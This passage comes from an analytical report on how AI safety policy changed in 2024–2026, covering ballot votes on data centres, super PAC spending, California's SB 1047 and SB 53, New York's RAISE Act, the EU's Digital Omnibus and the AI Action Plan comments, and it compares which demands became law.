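Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are better evidence of what voters think than the congressional races are, because the votes were only about data centres and not also about a candidate's party, personality or views on other subjects.

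These results still do not show that 98 per cent of American communities would vote the same way, because towns usually hold such a vote when some residents are already angry or a company has made a proposal. They also do not show that voters fear extinction. The published super PAC totals cover federal candidates, not ballot measures, so they do not show which side spent more on these votes.

Still, the money had plainly not bought a favourable climate for AI by November. Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of the largest donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

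### AI company money on both sides

The lobbying figures and the Brussels meetings support part of the industry-led account. Companies have more chances than anyone else to tell officials what AI can do and which rules would be reasonable. But officials do not necessarily do as companies ask. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that the industry's gifts to Donald Trump's incoming administration brought clear "returns" in policy. Trump had his own reasons to favour deregulation, however, and might have chosen the same policies without the gifts.

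The campaign-led account is also partly right. As Sacks says, the push for stricter rules is organised and well funded. Super PACs on that side spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, or 61 per cent, and donors have paid for advisers and think tanks in Washington for years. But he is wrong to assume that this effort must have produced the public's hostility, which grew mainly around data centres, while the best-funded adverts were about healthcare.

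The largest known gift to the safety side came from an AI company, so it is hard to say whether it counts as industry or campaign money. Sacks can call Anthropic's $40 million regulatory capture or funding for doomers, and it could be both. The Campaign Legal Center combines Anthropic's gifts with those of OpenAI's president and investors and treats them as one operation by "Big AI". Counted that way, the industry spent about $23 million on the Bores race, but $15 million of that was spent supporting a candidate and $8 million trying to defeat the same candidate. People at OpenAI also funded opposing sides. Its president financed Leading the Future, while some of its staff gave to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First.

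Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of its super PACs, and that the super PACs' losses have reduced that power. The same may happen to Leading the Future, but even after a defeat in South Carolina, $20 million is just as frightening to a state legislator with a small campaign fund. If some of these legislators quietly drop their bills, the money will have had an effect that doesn't appear in spending reports or election results.

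## Which framings reached the law?

Legislators leave little evidence of who persuaded them when they quietly drop a bill, but more when they rewrite one, because anyone can compare the versions. In the cases below, duties to disclose information survived far more often than limits on what companies may build.

Tran and colleagues, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, warn that a law can match a group's wishes without the group having caused it. They add that computational studies have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. The most useful evidence therefore comes from issues where scientists, companies and voters wanted different things.

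### California: a veto, an expert panel and a narrower law

In 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected to new liability for harm and to identity checks on customers of cloud computing services.

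Scientists disagreed about the bill, so legislators could not simply follow their advice. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun opposed it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported Li's criticism. Li had recently founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, and LeCun worked for Meta, which also opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it might miss small but dangerous ones, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that "some of the leading AI minds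 on the planet" had crafted the bill. Both men claimed to speak for expert knowledge, but Newsom framed the problem as a lack of evidence, which made further study part of the remedy.

Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders for that study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, and it took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" policy, in which companies publish safety information, employees can report dangers without punishment, outsiders evaluate models and somebody collects reports of harm. It cited the history of tobacco and oil companies to show why outsiders should check a company's claims. It also argued that governments need not wait for observed harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

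Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted the irony that a panel co-led by an opponent of SB 1047 had mostly recommended policies like those Newsom had vetoed, though the panel hardly discussed liability. Wiener then put many of the recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. The table compares SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
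|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same as July |
| Outside audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Companies disclose whether they have it | Not required |
| Models with an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban on release | No ban on release |
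| Revenue at which the main duties begin | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |

The panel's influence on the text is unusually well documented. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says the bill is meant to implement the panel's report and attributes particular amendments, including the audits, to the panel's recommendations. When Newsom signed the law, the panel's three leaders said it moved the state towards their principles, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

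But in the last weeks legislators removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold. Industry groups had been lobbying against the bill, mostly in private. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The timing suggests industry influence, but Transformer does not report who asked for the audits to be removed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted the panel's statement that "Transparency alone is insufficient" to criticise the result.

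Newsom's stated reasons for the veto cannot fully explain why he signed SB 53, because the new law also singles out developers by size. He may have changed his mind, since the panel called such thresholds imperfect but necessary and said that evidence of danger had grown. The more obvious change is that SB 53 demands much less of companies. Under SB 1047, a first violation could cost up to 10 per cent of the value of the computing used to train a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would be $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing, whereas SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation.

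Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of the law requires companies to do what they already claimed to be doing. Senator Scott Wiener presented this as an advantage, and his office described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, but other parts of the industry, including the trade group Chamber of Progress, opposed even this version, so Newsom did not simply do what the industry wanted. The experts supplied most of the list of duties, but the duties that companies disliked most did not make it into the law.

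### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions before it became law. Bommasani and colleagues described an early version that would have required companies to undergo annual outside audits. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

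Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the restriction on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text into line with California's. Companies still have to publish their safety plans, and they have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the companies.

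Hochul was partly copying California, so New York's amendments are not independent evidence that disclosure is the most persuasive demand. Copying also made commercial sense for companies that would otherwise have had to follow two sets of rules. About a week before she signed, President Donald Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, which may have encouraged her to choose a milder one.

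### The attempt to override state laws

Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, using the familiar arguments about a patchwork of laws and the race with China. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The campaign against the ban mainly raised concerns other than extinction. Republican governors defended the rights of states, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep laws that protect children and stop AI from copying musicians' voices.

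Fewer senators wanted state regulation than voted to remove the ban on it. The ban was going to fail anyway, because a compromise had collapsed when Blackburn withdrew her support. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, also voted to remove it.

The administration kept trying to limit state AI rules. In its AI Action Plan three weeks later, it told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. IAPP's *AI in every home* described this as going as far as possible without legislation. Trump's December 2025 order added lawsuits against states. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, saw this as support for industry lobbyists at the expense of consumers and advocates.

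The order does show some influence from the other side. It makes an exception for child safety laws, and concern about child safety had helped to defeat the ban in the Senate. It makes no similar exception for laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53.

The word "patchwork" also exaggerates how active the states were on AI safety. MultiState (2025) tracked 1,102 AI-related state bills in that year's sessions, but only a dozen, about 1 per cent, were AI safety bills. Another 33 proposed broad consumer protections but made little progress. Counting bills also overstates the burden on companies, because most bills never become law.

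The Democrats' victory in November 2026 did not cancel the order, because an election does not automatically reverse executive policy (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). But an order cannot override a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a statute, and from January 2027 that would require Democratic support in both chambers. Democrats who want stricter rules could accept a national standard if it were strong enough, so the argument may move from whether to override state laws to what would replace them.

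### Competitiveness and the European timetable

The European Union's AI Act applies in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. A report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, persuaded many officials that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's economy. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to the high-risk rules and those on general-purpose models. The European Commission publicly refused.

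In November the Commission changed course and proposed the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as simplification. The package would delay many of the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, to December 2027. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said it would "let loose unsafe AI systems", as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recorded. The European Parliament and national governments have to agree to the changes before they become law.

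The Commission also had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards on how to comply were late. But in the same package, the Commission proposed to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, a duty that did not depend on those standards. The competitiveness argument explains that change better than the late standards do.

Pressure from companies is also only a partial explanation. Companies had asked for a delay to the rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission left most of those rules in place. The delay therefore mainly affected rules against immediate harms, while the rules on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models stayed on schedule. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis might expect this outcome, but the arguments for delay were about costs and growth, and hardly anyone cited extinction.

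### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

On 14 September 2026 Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). Franzen describes it as a set of corporate commitments to company-run safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. It creates no regulator, though it leaves room for later legislation. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters.

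The best evidence suggests that the accord's wording came from a company. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, started the discussions and circulated language that became the accord. A voluntary agreement also suits companies because no regulator can fine them under it. SB 53 had lost its compulsory audits a year earlier, and under the accord companies accepted audits whose terms they could influence.

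Company influence explains the timing less well, because the companies could have offered the same promises a year earlier. That month, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, and more than 100 experts had asked for independent evaluators inside every leading company. The accord resembles the experts' request, but the companies hire the auditors themselves, so Karpf's doubts about the independence of evaluators apply to it even more than to Amodei's plan.

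Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, so voters could have influenced it only through what politicians expected them to do. Rising opposition to data centres gave him a reason to show some concern about AI. The election defeat did not convert him to binding rules, since he still rejected "robust regulation" two weeks later. Pressure from scientists and voters may explain why the White House wanted an agreement at all, but no published evidence shows how much each contributed. Trump also did not have to change his mind about extinction, because a person can think the risk is a hoax and still want companies to check their security.

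### Ten thousand comments on one plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 allows a broader comparison because the White House first asked the public what the plan should contain. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to classify the 10,068 published comments and read 45 closely. Technology companies mostly asked for light regulation, more infrastructure and a single set of national rules. Civil society groups asked for protection from bias and for ways to hold companies accountable when AI harmed people. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. The study came out a month before the plan, so it doesn't show which requests the plan adopted.

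IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared 755 comments from organisations with the finished plan. The plan included the organisations' common requests for AI education, more electricity for data centres and cooperation between government and business. It left out other common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. The plan did not mention copyright, which nearly all of the more than 9,000 individual commenters had raised.

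Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Whose Voice Counts?* by comparing topics. They found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns and gave less prominence to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. Topics are an imperfect measure of influence, since a resident who opposes data centres and an official who promotes them are both writing about data centres. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of three countries, includes in its subtitle the broader complaint that policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens. The study also found that the mix of respondents depended on how each government asked for comments.

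In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Dinesh searched the plan's text for specific requests that companies had made. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan said the government would explore one. The plan also included exemptions from environmental reviews, which OpenAI had requested. These matches are much better evidence of company influence than a shared enthusiasm for innovation, although others may have suggested the same measures.

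Some of Dinesh's other arguments are weaker. He says the matches are not coincidences, because the law requires agencies to consider comments. But that duty applies when agencies make binding rules, and the plan was only advisory. He also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, which anyone may download and modify, because he says no other leading company discussed them. OpenAI did, in a passage that Carvão and colleagues quote. Vice President JD Vance had also warned as a senator that early regulation could protect established companies from competition, and supporters of open models had welcomed his remarks.

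The administration may have influenced the companies' language as well. Trump had promised in January to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In March OpenAI asked for the "freedom to innovate" in a submission, The Hill reported. A company that wants a favour from a new government has good reason to adopt that government's framing. Later in 2025 the White House asked which AI rules it should cut, a request that by its wording favoured people who wanted fewer rules. The industry "embraced it fully", according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025).

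Export controls are the clearest case in which leading companies lost. Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted looser limits on selling AI technology abroad, but the plan called for stronger enforcement. Dinesh concludes that national security can outweigh industry influence. But Anthropic had asked for stricter controls, so one company also won over its competitors.

### How party politics affects which demands survive

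AI was not always a partisan subject. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state laws on AI from 2019 to 2022, when bills often had support from both parties. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can trigger party conflict:

- how people define the problem;
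- which policy tools they propose;
- who takes part in the debate;
- which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

Early supporters of AI laws could avoid partisan conflict by what the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For example, they might present a bill on biased algorithms as insurance regulation, which divides the parties less than civil rights does. Academics were useful allies because both parties found them credible. Avoiding partisan conflict became harder as AI got tied to issues on which each party already had a position, lobbying became more coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

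Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. Still, the theory fits what happened later. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, Representative Troy Downing, a Republican, said the other side wanted "a heavier hand in regulation" while he wanted a more permissive approach. The theory also offers a possible reason for the success of disclosure that has little to do with lobbying. A Republican who dislikes regulation can accept a published safety plan more easily than a new agency with power to block products.

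| Demand | Some of its supporters | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | California's expert panel, Anthropic | Law in California and New York |
| Reports of serious incidents | The panel, safety groups | Law in California and New York |
| Outside audits | Safety groups, many scientists | Dropped from SB 53, voluntary in the White House accord |
| Limits on training with copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals who commented on the Action Plan | Absent from the plan |
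| Stricter export controls on chips | Anthropic, security officials | In force, and extended in November 2026 |
| Licences for the most advanced models | Sam Altman in 2023 | No US law |
| A pause, or a ban on superintelligence | Campaigners, Hinton and Bengio | No US law |

Companies' costs, expert advice and the number of people asking for something did not decide policy on their own. Chip exports remain restricted even though the controls cost Nvidia sales. California dropped the audits, although expert advice probably favoured keeping them, and the Action Plan did not deal with copyright, although many people had asked for that. Disclosure and incident reports had three advantages that a pause lacks: experts recommended them, they cost companies little, and they did not require anyone to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

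Export licences show that governments will impose strict limits on AI when they see a threat from a rival country. A few chipmakers also bear most of the cost of lost sales, and officials can tell voters that China is the loser. Nobody has found an equally popular way to describe limits on what American companies may build at home.

Audits may soon test these explanations better. The six companies in the accord are due to have hired auditors by the end of December, so they could no longer object that a law requiring audits would impose an entirely new cost. If they then supported such a law, they probably resisted earlier because of the expense, but if they still opposed it, they more likely don't want a government to be able to punish them for the results.
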